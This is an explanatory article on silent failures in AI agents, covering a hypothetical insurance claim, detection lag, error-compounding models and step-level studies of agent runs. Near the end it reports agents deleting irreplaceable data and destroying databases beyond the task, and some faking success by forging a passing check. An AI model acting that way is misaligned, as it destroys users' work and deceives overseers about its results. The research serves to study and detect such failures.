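# Silent failures in AI systems: hidden errors, reasoning records and late discovery

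## What a silent failure is

A silent failure is an error in an AI system's output or action that triggers no usable warning when it happens, so people and other software treat the result as normal. People learn of the error later, from an audit, a complaint or the harm itself. Detection lag is the time from the first wrong output until someone who can act on the error recognises it. The error can spread during that time, because organisations often use one system's output in the next system's decisions.

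### One claim, followed through

In a hypothetical case, a household insurer uses an AI assistant to settle small claims. The insurer's policy used to give customers 30 days to report water damage and now gives them 60. A customer reports a leak after 45 days, and the assistant begins processing the claim.

The assistant is an agent, an AI model that works through many steps, using tools and acting on their results. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) describes a cycle in which the model interprets a goal, plans subtasks, calls tools, observes the results, revises its behaviour and produces an outcome. The assistant's first tool call is a search for the policy, which returns the old wording. Fetching documents or data for a model to use in its answer is called retrieval.

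The search tool is working as designed. It ranks documents by how close their meaning is to that of the question, and an amendment barely changes that closeness. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a change from 30 days to 60. The two versions score almost the same, and the tool cannot tell them apart without information about time. The newer document may even rank far below the older one. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) describes an engineer who asks whether a software vulnerability is still unpatched. The note announcing the fix ranked 420th in a collection of 2,300 documents because it used the vocabulary of software releases, while the question used the vocabulary of security flaws. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) names the failure that can follow, in which evidence that was once valid supports an answer that is no longer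 correct.

The assistant then writes that the limit is 30 days, that 45 is more than 30, and that the insurer may therefore decline. The text a model writes while working towards an answer is called its reasoning trace. A supervisor reading this one would find no mistake in it.

The assistant then gives its decision a confidence of 96%. The insurer's staff review only decisions below 90%, so nobody checks this one. "Declined, late notification" goes into the customer's file. At renewal, a pricing program reads the entry and raises the premium. When the customer claims again, for a broken window, a second assistant finds a history of late reporting and requires extra proof. Seven months after the first decision, the customer complains and a clerk opens the file.

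The original mistake was in retrieval, so a model that reasoned better would have reached the same refusal, perhaps with a higher confidence score. In a reasoning error, the agent would have had the 60-day wording in front of it and still judged 45 days to be late, which a careful reader could catch from the trace alone. Confidence weighting means using a confidence score to decide which source, answer or case to trust, act on or send for review, as the insurer does with its 90% rule. The score of 96% may be a fair estimate of how well the decision fits the clause, but the insurer uses it as an estimate that the decision is right, which also depends on whether the clause is in force. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the rate of right answers.

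Real insurance claims also involve linked judgments. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test set of 3,780 auto, property and health insurance cases based on real claim materials, contains 86,656 judgments on single rules. Models that did well on those judgments did not reliably reach correct decisions on whole claims.

The clerk will want the activity log, which records the system's inputs, retrieved material, tool calls, outputs, versions and approvals. A complete log shows which version of the policy the search returned, even if the trace does not. It will also list every step as successful.

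### Crashes, refusals and visible errors

The same claim could have gone wrong in less troublesome ways.

| Outcome | What happens to the claim | What the insurer knows that day |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | The policy search times out and the run stops | There is an error message and the claim is still open |
| Honest refusal | The agent finds two wordings and answers that it cannot determine which applies | A member of staff has to decide |
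| Error spotted at once | The agent declines, and a clerk who knows the current wording reverses the decision | The agent made a mistake, and no later decision has used it |
| Silent failure | The agent declines and writes the entry | Nothing unusual |

Engineers had words for most of this before language models existed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes a fault (the cause), an error (the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure) and a failure (the point at which the service departs from correct service). It calls a failure "signaled" if a detecting mechanism gives a warning and "unsignaled" if none does. In those terms, the claims case is an unsignaled content failure. The paper uses "silent failure" for a system that delivers no output at all, but AI researchers now use the phrase for systems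 that deliver output, some of it wrong.

Two 2026 papers define silent failures with different scope, but both describe a faulty result that shows no sign of failure. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) defines one as a response from an API (the interface through which one program queries another) that has a success status but does not answer the request. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) requires that the returned value be wrong in a way that matters to the task, plausible, valid in form and free of any failure signal.

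Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of the missing error signal at 167 points in recorded e-commerce workflows. They prepared three versions of each point: one with the correct value, one with a plausible wrong value and one with an open failure. Ten language models then continued from the same points. The wrong values roughly halved task success compared with the correct ones. The models coped consistently better with the open failures, where an error message gave them a reason to look elsewhere.

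Honest refusal also depends on such a reason. Dip and colleagues gave seven models faulty counts along with a warning that the count had failed a check, and 70.1% of the answers were still wrong. With a short instruction permitting the answer "cannot be determined", 18.2% were wrong, though individual models ranged from 0% to 59%. A similar permission changed almost nothing when the models had no evidence from the check. The definition of a silent failure refers to a *usable* warning because many of the agents mentioned the warning and still reported the wrong number.

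### Silent to whom?

Whether an error is silent depends on the checks in place, so it makes little sense to ask without naming them. For example, a wrong entry in a customer's file can pass the database's format check because its format is valid. It can also pass a check of the reasoning, yet anyone with the current policy would see the mistake in a minute.

One of the faults that Dip and colleagues study makes this exact. An agent asks a catalogue how many records meet conditions A and B, and the catalogue ignores B. The reply is well formed and consistent with itself, so no inspection of the reply can expose the fault. Two more queries can. Writing N for the number of records returned, any correct catalogue must satisfy

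N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A).

Suppose 120 records meet condition A. Searches for "A and B" and "A and not B" should then return 120 records in total, but a catalogue that ignores B returns 120 for each search, or 240 in total. A program can detect the fault by comparing that total with the count for A alone, but a person who reads only one of the replies would not see it.

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) defines a silent failure as a code repair that passes syntax and functional tests and then fails a security check. This definition depends on the order of the checks.

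Giving an observer more information can make an error harder to notice. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) had AI judges (models that assess another model's output) check whether cited internet standards were still in force. With a correct record of amendments, the judges caught nearly every replaced document. The researchers then deleted the relevant link from the record for 24 of the replaced documents. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 1 of the 24 with the incomplete record and 23 with only the texts. The other three judges also did worse with the incomplete record than with only the texts. Similarly, if an insurer gave its reviewers a policy register with one amendment missing, they might miss an otherwise obvious error, making the failure silent.

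The choice of observer also affects how common silent failures appear to be. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) call a failure invisible when the user gives no overt sign of a problem. By that standard, 79% of the failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 were invisible. But 63% of the conversations had only one user message, so the user had no later turn in which to object. In longer conversations, 50% of the failures were invisible.

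### Gray failure and latent failures

Cloud engineers encountered this mismatch between observers earlier. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) draws on incidents in Microsoft's Azure service to describe components that degrade without stopping. Its standard example is a server whose request-handling module is stuck while its heartbeat module, which regularly signals that the server is running, still works. The failure detector receives the heartbeat and reports the server as healthy, but applications that need the server get no response.

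Huang and colleagues define gray failure as a case where at least one application observes that the system is unhealthy while the system's own observer finds it healthy. If both detect a problem, it is an ordinary crash, and repair soon begins. If only the observer does, engineers can act before users are affected. If neither does, they treat the system as working, or as having at most a minor latent fault.

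The claims case fits this scheme only in part. The pricing program is a user of the customer's file, and it detects no error because it can read a false entry as easily as a true one. Unless the customer knows the new wording, every party finds the system healthy, and the case falls in the cell classed as harmless in the gray failure model. Gray failures also tend to worsen until the system goes down and the detector registers the fault, as when a program slowly uses up a machine's memory. A wrong entry in a file does not tend to worsen, and it may never have an effect that forces its discovery.

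Accident research offers a closer match on timing. The psychologist James Reason studied disasters such as Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the ferry accident at Zeebrugge. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) distinguishes active failures from latent ones. Active failures have an immediate adverse effect and usually involve front-line staff. Latent failures are decisions whose damage lies dormant until local conditions trigger it, and designers, managers and maintenance staff are the most likely to produce them. Reason compares them to pathogens living in the body. In one analysis of nuclear plant events from 1983 and 1984, operators initiated only about 8% of 387 root causes.

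On this view, the insurer's latent failure happened on the day someone loaded the new policy and left the old one searchable. It did no damage until a customer reported a leak between day 31 and day 60. Reason adds that layers of defence make a system opaque to the people who control it. The 90% rule had this effect, because it was meant to catch doubtful cases but kept staff away from this one. Reason admitted that the pathogen idea was far from a workable theory and would be worth little if investigators could identify latent failures only in retrospect. The idea of silent failures in AI would also be worth little if investigators could identify them only in retrospect.

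### What language models add

People eventually notice a stuck server because it produces nothing, but a language model that receives faulty material still produces fluent text. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) calls a failure "fail-plausible" when a language model turns an internal error into believable but false content. For example, one assistant wrote an industry analysis from captured error messages. In a gray failure the detector lacks a signal, whereas Wu argues that a fail-plausible failure gives the human reader a false one.

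Wu attributes the failure to the surrounding system, which fed error messages to a model that handled them like any other text. The superseded policy is a milder case, since the document was real and the model invented nothing, but the effect on the reader is similar. A refusal letter that quotes an actual clause and gets its arithmetic right looks like careful work, and a busy reviewer tends to check for those features.

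### Evaluation blindness

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) formally defines the general condition. Evaluation blindness occurs when every measurement in use looks normal while the system is failing. More exactly, a failing state is blind with respect to a measurement if its values are indistinguishable, within a set tolerance, from those of a working system, and no other signal flags the discrepancy.

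The test for it is yes or no. Let *s* be the state of the system and **M** the set of measurements that its operators have deployed. Then

- δ(*s*, **M**) = 1 if at least one measurement in **M** gives a value outside its normal range;
- δ(*s*, **M**) = 0 if none does.

A failure with δ = 0 is evaluation-blind. Suppose the insurer tracks error rates, response times, valid database entries and average confidence. The wrong refusal changes none of these, so δ = 0. If the insurer adds a check that compares the date of each retrieved policy with a register of current ones, δ becomes 1, although the agent and its mistake are unchanged. While **M** stays fixed, the expected time to detection is infinite. The failure is found only if someone adds a measurement or audits the outputs, or if harm produces a signal outside **M**.

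Bajaj then asks what the operators could have measured. Blindness is incidental if the available signals would have revealed the fault but nobody had installed the check, and the remedy is to install it. Bajaj classifies most of the deployment failures from a collection of incidents as incidental. Blindness is structural if no function of the available signals could reveal the fault, so detecting it requires a new kind of evidence.

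Whether an outdated value can be detected depends largely on what evidence counts as available. Zhang and colleagues left outdated values out of their experiment because an agent cannot recognise a value as stale without earlier or dated evidence, which their agents did not have. An agent that holds only the old policy likewise has no way to tell that it is outdated, but the insurer could find out because the amendment is in its own records.

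Bajaj's main example of structural blindness has the same problem. A bug in TRL, an open-source library for training language models, replaced a ratio that the program should have calculated for each token (a word or piece of a word) with an average over the whole sequence. Training loss, the usual measure of progress, fell as normal, and a contributor found the bug only by comparing the code with a published specification. Bajaj holds that no measurement during training could have exposed the bug without that comparison, but also lists an audit of the per-token ratios as a way to detect it. A team could run that audit during training. If the audit would have exposed the bug, the blindness was incidental, and the bug went unnoticed because nobody had thought to write the check.

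## How errors compound and how delay adds to harm

Until someone installs the missing check, later steps of the same task can build on a silent error, and the fault that caused it can produce more wrong decisions every day. Simple models show how fast the damage grows and what slows it. All the insurer's figures in these models are invented.

### The product rule

Suppose an agent must complete N steps and gets each one right with probability p. If the steps are independent, the chance that it gets all of them right is p<sup>N</sup>. At 95% per step, an agent completes 20 steps without a mistake about 36% of the time.

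*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a task can be before the chance of success drops to a chosen level. For a 50% chance, the length is about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, where p is the accuracy at each step. That gives 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy can make a large difference on a long task. The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, errors are independent and the agent never corrects a mistake.

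Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need for the task. Doubling a task's length then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The rule fitted data from the research organisation METR roughly as well as METR's own curve did. Ord gave up the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the data, which implied that the failure rate falls as a task continues.

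That conclusion is also in doubt, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half carry 20%. At the first step, 10.5% of all runs fail. After 20 steps nearly all runs of the hard tasks have failed, so the failure rate among the surviving runs is about 1.3%, although the rate never changed within any task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that METR's type of curve cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the explanations, and Zhao used them to analyze METR's data, under assumptions the data cannot verify. For five frontier models in an older release of the data, the results counted against a constant or falling rate. In a newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained its human completion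 times.

### Correlated errors and corrected ones

Errors are not independent when several steps rely on one source. Suppose all 20 steps use the same policy document, and the document is out of date in 5% of runs. Each step is still right 95% of the time, and the average is still one wrong step per run, but the agent now gets every step right in 95% of runs and every step wrong in the other 5%. The product rule's estimate of 36% is far too low for flawless runs, and the rule doesn't account for the runs in which every step is wrong. Those runs may also be harder to spot, because steps based on the same wrong document are consistent with one another.

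Song and Cai (2026), in *World Model Science*, found that errors clustered in this way when agents handled simulated retail customer service. A model that assumed errors were independent matched the agents' average error rate but underestimated the clustering and the large bursts.

Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers they planted, the less accurate the later turns were, although recent models that reason before answering did not show this effect. The overall success rate may not reveal such dependence. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found that a product-rule curve gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and synthetic task, yet accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Wang,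 Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 and found instead that success held up or declined gently as tasks grew from a small size, then dropped sharply.

The product rule also wrongly treats every mistake as final, when agents and people correct some of them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a run that can be clean, contaminated or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. With no recovery, about 5% of runs are clean after 100 steps, as the product rule predicts. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% are clean after 100 steps.

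Recovery usually depends on someone or something detecting the error, so the chance of recovering from a silent error is close to zero, and the pessimistic version of the model fits best. Having evidence of the error does not ensure recovery either. In most of the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the record contradicted the error before the failure, but agents rarely acted on it.

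### Delay and reuse

The product rule describes one task, but an outdated policy affects every similar claim. Suppose the insurer makes 2,000 decisions a day and 1% of them are silently wrong. That makes 20 wrong decisions after one day and 1,200 after 60 days. This direct harm grows in proportion to the detection lag.

Reusing wrong entries adds to the harm, because later decisions draw on them. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same process in groups of agents, which store unverified claims and later treat them as premises. In a database example from Wang, Bai and colleagues, an early table wrongly includes deleted records, and every later analysis uses the inflated figures.

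Suppose each wrong entry leads to 0.1 further wrong decisions a day. After T days there are 20T wrong entries, and the older ones have had longer to cause trouble. Adding up their effects gives

0.1 × 20 × T²/2 = T²

secondary errors. They overtake the direct errors at 20 days and reach about 3,600 after 60. Discovery at 30 days instead of 60 would halve the direct errors but cut the secondary ones by three quarters.

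This calculation counts only the first generation of copies. If secondary errors also enter files and spread at the same rate, growth becomes exponential.

| Detection lag | Direct errors | First-generation copies | Total if copies also spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| 10 days | 200 | 100 | about 340 |
| 30 days | 600 | 900 | about 3,800 |
| 60 days | 1,200 | 3,600 | about 80,000 |

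The last figure is impossible, because by day 47 the formula predicts more than 2,000 wrong decisions a day, which is more decisions than the insurer makes. In reality, the growth in errors has to level off as fewer correct decisions are left to go wrong.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, build that limit into a model of how a false claim spreads among agents that read one another's messages. Let β be the chance that an agent adopts the claim after reading a message that contains it, and δ the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round. The claim spreads at first if

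β × ρ > δ,

where ρ, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix showing which agent reads which, measures how strongly the agents are connected. Growth then slows as fewer agents remain to be convinced. Xie and colleagues planted false claims in four arrangements of agents and fitted the model to the results. The fitted δ was never above 2.5% per round, and the claim ended up with between 82% and 100% of the agents. The threshold has a gap, however. In a strictly one-way chain ρ is zero, so the test gives no warning even though a false claim can still travel to the end.

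The same balance applies to the insurer. If routine work corrected 15% of the wrong entries each day, while reuse added 10%, the number of uncorrected entries would level off at 400. Routine work is unlikely to correct silent errors nearly that fast, because staff have no reason to reopen the files.

Passing material along does not always make it worse. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had language models take turns revising an answer and scored its claims against reference facts. In chains of three, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, though factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The models in those chains could rewrite what they received, but the insurer's pricing program can only use the entry in the file as given.

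### How long sampled review takes

Many organisations check a sample of decisions, and the expected wait for a first catch follows from two numbers. Let r be the share of decisions that reviewers check, chosen at random, and s the probability that a reviewer who sees an error recognises it. Each wrong decision then has a chance r × s of being the one that exposes the fault. The expected number of wrong decisions up to and including the first catch is

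1/(r × s).

With r = 5% and s = 30%, the first error caught is, on average, about the 67th. Reaching it takes a little over three days if the fault causes 20 errors a day, and about 11 months if it causes 0.2.

How soon a fault is caught depends heavily on luck. Half the time it is caught within 46 errors, but about one time in 20 it takes roughly 200 or more. The rare fault takes more than two and a half years to produce 200 errors.

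The common fault and the rare one both produce 67 direct errors on average before discovery, but the rare fault takes much longer to discover, so its errors have more time to be reused. If each wrong entry causes 0.1 further errors per day, the common fault would cause about 11 secondary errors over an average discovery lag, and the rare one about 1,100. A rare fault can therefore do more total damage than a common one under the same review scheme.

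The formula also assumes that someone traces the first detected error to its cause. A clerk may instead treat the error as a one-off, correct that file and leave the old policy in the search tool. The insurer then knows of one wrong decision, while the old policy can continue to cause others.

### Shared blind spots and low-confidence review

The value of s depends on the reviewer's skill and on what the reviewer can see. Suppose the insurer's reviewers check 5% of decisions and catch errors at the same rate as Gemini 3.1 Pro in Shah and colleagues' study. The expected number of errors up to the first catch is 21 at the model's rate without the faulty amendment record (23 in 24), and 480 at its rate with that record (1 in 24).

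Wang, Wen and colleagues observe that verifiers often share the information of the agent they check. If the insurer's reviewers look up the policy with the assistant's search tool, they too will read the 30-day limit and approve the refusal, so s is zero and the expected wait is infinite, even if they check all 2,000 decisions. Two reviewers who each catch 30% of errors independently will together catch 51%, but adding a second reviewer does not help if both read the same outdated policy. A reviewer who consults the register of current policies might catch nearly all of these errors.

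An average value of s can hide such a gap. Suppose reviewers recognise 60% of arithmetic mistakes but never recognise an outdated policy, and the two kinds of error are equally common. The average is 30%, and the formula correctly gives 67 errors before the first catch. But that catch will always be an arithmetic mistake, and the outdated policy will stay in use.

Reviewing low-confidence decisions changes r, the share of *wrong* decisions that are reviewed. Suppose the insurer's staff check the 100 least confident decisions each day, which is still 5% of the total. If half of the 20 daily errors fall in that group, r is 50%, and the expected number of errors up to the first catch drops from 67 to about 7. But if the outdated policy produces only confident refusals, as in the claim that scored 96%, none of the errors reach a reviewer and r is zero.

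A small random sample protects against this. If staff use 80 of their 100 reviews on the least confident decisions and 20 on a random sample of the rest, they will see about 1% of the confident errors. With s at 30%, they will catch the first one after about 320 errors, or 16 days. That is slow, but if all 100 reviews went to the low-confidence group, they would never catch one.

### Where the models mislead

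These models measure the number of errors, but harm does not always grow in proportion to that number. If the insurer has overcharged 1,200 customers by a few dollars, one program can find and refund them all, and a lag of 60 days may do little more harm than a lag of 30. If the insurer wrongly refuses a repair, damp can spread through the house while the customer waits. Harm can also increase sharply at a deadline, such as the last day to appeal, when one more day of delay can matter more than the previous month's delay.

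Errors may also cancel out. Suppose 1,200 premiums are each wrong by $10, and each is equally likely to be too high or too low. The insurer's total income will typically be off by about $350. If every premium is too high, the total will be off by $12,000. Even when errors cancel out in the total, each customer is still charged the wrong amount, and anyone who watches only totals will find the fault harder to notice. Errors from an outdated notice period don't cancel out, because they always push decisions towards refusal.

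When a single error is irreversible, how long it takes to detect may hardly matter. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe an agent that deletes a database backup before it has finished transferring the data. If the transfer then fails, discovering the error within a minute is little better than discovering it a month later.

In the three-state model, a contaminated run with a 25% chance of recovery and a 5% chance of permanent failure at each step recovers before it fails 83% of the time. With a 1% chance of recovery, it recovers first only 17% of the time. If the wrong action itself causes the permanent loss, there is no contaminated period in which to recover, so a check can prevent the loss only if it runs before the agent acts.

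## Step-by-step studies of where agents go wrong

Using the models of compounding errors requires measuring how often agents go wrong and how often they recover. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) estimates both from 2,518 agent runs. In 1,851 runs, agents carried out tasks in a Linux terminal, which the paper calls computer use. In 565 they fixed bugs in real software projects, and in 102 they analysed biological data. The terminal runs averaged 33 steps, the software runs 28 and the biology runs 10, though some runs reached 200. All the tasks came from benchmarks (standard test sets), and the terminal and software agents used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

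### How annotators judged a step

Each step consists of a thought, an action and the environment's response. Human annotators judged only the thought and the action, and they marked a step as wrong if it met three conditions:

- The agent committed itself to a decision that changed something, as opposed to just reading a file.
- The decision was wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point.
- The decision led away from any path that could still solve the task.

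The first mistake is the earliest such step. Two annotators looked for it independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step was the first mistake. A run could contain a mistake and still succeed if a later step made up for it, so the runs fall into four groups, according to whether they contained a mistake and whether they succeeded.

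| | Task solved | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| First mistake found | 343 runs | 783 runs |
| No first mistake found | 804 runs | 588 runs |

The second condition rules out hindsight, which limits what the method can find. In the water-damage claim, the insurer's assistant had only the old policy wording, and each of its steps was reasonable given that wording. An annotator following these rules would probably find no first mistake in the run, even though the refusal was wrong.

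### After the first mistake

Agents failed the task in 69.5% of the 1,126 runs with a first mistake. AI judges that read the agents' later reasoning found that the agent never acknowledged the mistake in 38.5% of the runs, and in 72.6% it carried on without correcting it, for instance by repeating an action or declaring the task done. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their own mistake only about one time in seven.

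All three occurred together in 13.7% of the runs, less than the roughly 19% expected if they were unrelated, because the agents that missed their mistakes were often not the ones that failed. Software agents overlooked the mistake in 76% of cases and still solved the task 72% of the time. Computer-use agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each environment gives. A software agent can run the project's tests to expose a fault and confirm its repair, even if it never works out which of its earlier steps was wrong. A terminal task may show that something is broken without showing how to fix it, so the agent can detect the problem but remain stuck. Within each field, recovery rates for agents that noticed the mistake and agents that did not differed by at most two percentage points. Pooling the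 fields would make noticing look harmful, because agents notice mistakes most often in computer use, where recovery is rare.

The explanation is plausible, but Rahman and colleagues did not remove the tests to see whether software agents stopped recovering. The fields also differ in their tasks, and the researchers describe the comparison between them as directional.

An AI judge also sorted 6,967 mistakes by type and by whether they were new (root mistakes) or followed from an earlier mistake (cascade mistakes). Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of all mistakes, but only 35% of them were root mistakes. Reasoning errors were much rarer, at 11% of all mistakes, and 69% of them were root mistakes. Planning and reasoning errors together made up 46% of first mistakes. The share of root mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third, so a mistake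 found late in a run is more likely to follow from an earlier one than to be new.

The mistake types are less certain than the step labels. A second AI judge agreed fairly well with the first on root versus cascade (a kappa of 0.64) but poorly on the exact type of mistake (0.30). Memory faults made up about 1% of the mistakes that Rahman and colleagues counted and stayed rare throughout the runs. Wang, Bai and colleagues, who also used a model to assign types, found instead that planning and memory failures came to dominate as tasks grew longer. Their judge agreed well with people on the 40 runs they checked. The results may differ because of the tasks or how each team defined its categories.

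### A two-state chain

The step labels also show that mistakes cluster. In software work, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

These rates define a simple chain in which each step is either correct or wrong and depends only on the step before. Let *a* be the chance that a wrong step follows a correct one, and *b* the chance that a correct step follows a wrong one. In software work *a* is 0.030 and *b* is 0.596. In the long run, the share of wrong steps is

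*a*/(*a* + *b*),

and a streak of wrong steps lasts 1/*b* steps on average. That gives streaks of 1.7 steps in software work and 2.4 in computer use. The chance that a run of 30 steps contains no mistake, if its first step is correct, is (1 − *a*)<sup>29</sup>.

| | Software | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong steps, from the chain | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Share of wrong steps, in the data | 4.3% | 10.9% |
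| Clean 30-step runs if errors were independent | 23% | 3% |
| Clean 30-step runs, from the chain | 41% | 21% |
| Runs with no wrong step, in the data | 54% | 55% |

The chain gets the share of wrong steps nearly right. It predicts clean runs better than the product rule does, but still predicts too few. Part of the gap comes from runs shorter than 30 steps. Much of the rest probably arises because the chain uses the same rates for every run, even though some tasks are easy and others hard.

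More than half of the computer-use runs had no wrong step, and their correct steps pull down the 5.3% figure, which makes the jump to 58.1% look larger. If the flawed runs were of average length, about 13% of their correct steps came just before a wrong one. A wrong step would then make the next one about four times as likely to be wrong, rather than the 11 times that the pooled rates suggest.

The chain also leaves out lasting damage. After a wrong step, a computer-use agent has a 42% chance of taking a correct one, yet only 19% of the flawed runs succeeded. An agent that has overwritten a file can take many correct steps without restoring it. The three-state model describes this situation better, because it treats a run as contaminated until something repairs it.

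### Whether mistakes in the record cause more mistakes

Wrong steps can cluster because a task is hard throughout, or because the first mistake damaged something that later steps need. A model may also make more mistakes just because its record already contains some, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Their running-total experiment isolates this effect by planting wrong answers in the record.

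The models had a list of words, each paired with a number. On each turn, they received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers scored each turn on whether the model updated its previous total correctly, so an earlier error did not count against later turns.

Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length alone reduced accuracy. Planted errors lowered it further. The effect of length almost disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, but errors in their own history still made these models less accurate.

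Qwen3 models in their reasoning mode did not show this effect, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers, and the set-up deleted old reasoning from the conversation, so each turn was close to a fresh start. Prompting other models to think step by step did not remove the effect, and instructions to recheck earlier totals gave mixed results. Showing models only the most recent turns helped, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on anything older.

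Later experiments suggest that the escape is narrower than it first looked. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each solution before writing their own. On mathematics, accuracy fell by around 10% to 20% for most of the open-weight models. Qwen3-32B, from the family that had escaped in the running-total task, fell from 65% to 41% on one set of competition problems. The strongest models lost less. On another set, one wrong solution lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 87.5% to 81.7% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 94.2% to 90.4%. Labelling the solution as wrong did not remove the effect. The two experiments probably differ because a wrong solution to the same problem gives the model a method to copy, while a wrong total does not.

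*Pigeonholing* (2026) also reports that models became more confident after seeing earlier answers in the context, even when those answers were wrong. Anyone who relies on a model's confidence may therefore trust a mistake more when the model repeats it.

Deleting mistakes from the record may help a model recover, but it does not undo the changes an agent has made to files and databases. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that accuracy in multi-turn mathematics partly recovered when the researchers removed the model's past replies. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the mistake also remains outside the record, using two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took 319 points at which an agent had saved a wrong value in a planning task, restored each point exactly,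 and let one of the newer models continue.

When the researchers added a truthful note identifying the mistake and giving the right value, the models got 66% of the next few values right, compared with 51% after an empty note of the same length. When the researchers instead rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have saved the right value, the share fell from 50% to 44%. The wrong value was still in the plan, and the record no longer gave the agent any reason to go back to it. This fits the account of software agents, which recover when feedback from their environment identifies the error. In the insurer's case, adding a note about the wrong refusal would be better than rewriting the assistant's history while leaving the customer's file unchanged.

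### Endings that looked right

Rahman and colleagues call a failed run silent if its last step looked correct, as it did in 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs. (A chart in the same paper gives 83.5%, with 70.7% for software and 87.6% for computer use.) A last step counts as correct if the agent did not make a wrong decision there, so just reading a file qualifies. A failed run with no labelled mistake always counts as silent. Someone who inspects only the last step would usually miss the failure, but the figure does not measure whether the finished work would pass a proper check.

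In the data behind the experiment on edited histories, agents declared the task done in 1,074 of 1,350 runs. In 393 of those, Pakhomov and colleagues found a wrong value in the saved data, even though the system had confirmed to the agent that the value was set successfully.

Agents could also do damage in runs that passed. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. Across both solved and failed runs, an AI judge flagged 65 unsafe actions, none of them required by the task. In 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk, and 75% of the actions were irreversible. The most common were overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. Some agents also faked success, for example by forging a passing check.

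Irreversible destructive actions were rare among solved runs, appearing in between 3 and 14 of the 1,147, or at most 1.2%, depending on the judge. Human annotators marked 54% of the 65 unsafe steps as correct because they were judging progress on the task, and an unsafe step can still make progress. Deleting someone else's data, for example, can free up disk space.

### Finding the first mistake

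People cannot read every step of every run, so Rahman and colleagues tested whether AI judges could find the first mistake. Their benchmark, TRAVERSE, contains 1,423 of the runs, with 44,341 labelled steps. On software runs, the best of six frontier models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified the right step 26.8% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so only 7.2% of the time. On computer-use runs, GPT-5.5 was the best, at 32.3%. The judges did better on the short science runs, where GPT-5.5 reached 63.2%.

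GPT-5.5 picked a step within three of the first mistake in 48.7% of the software runs, and the exact step in 21.9%. An approximate location could still save an investigator time, since reading seven steps is quicker than reading 28. The judges were much less reliable at deciding whether a software run contained a mistake at all than their scores would indicate. The best combined score for precision and recall was 69.9%, but flagging every run would have earned 67.5%.

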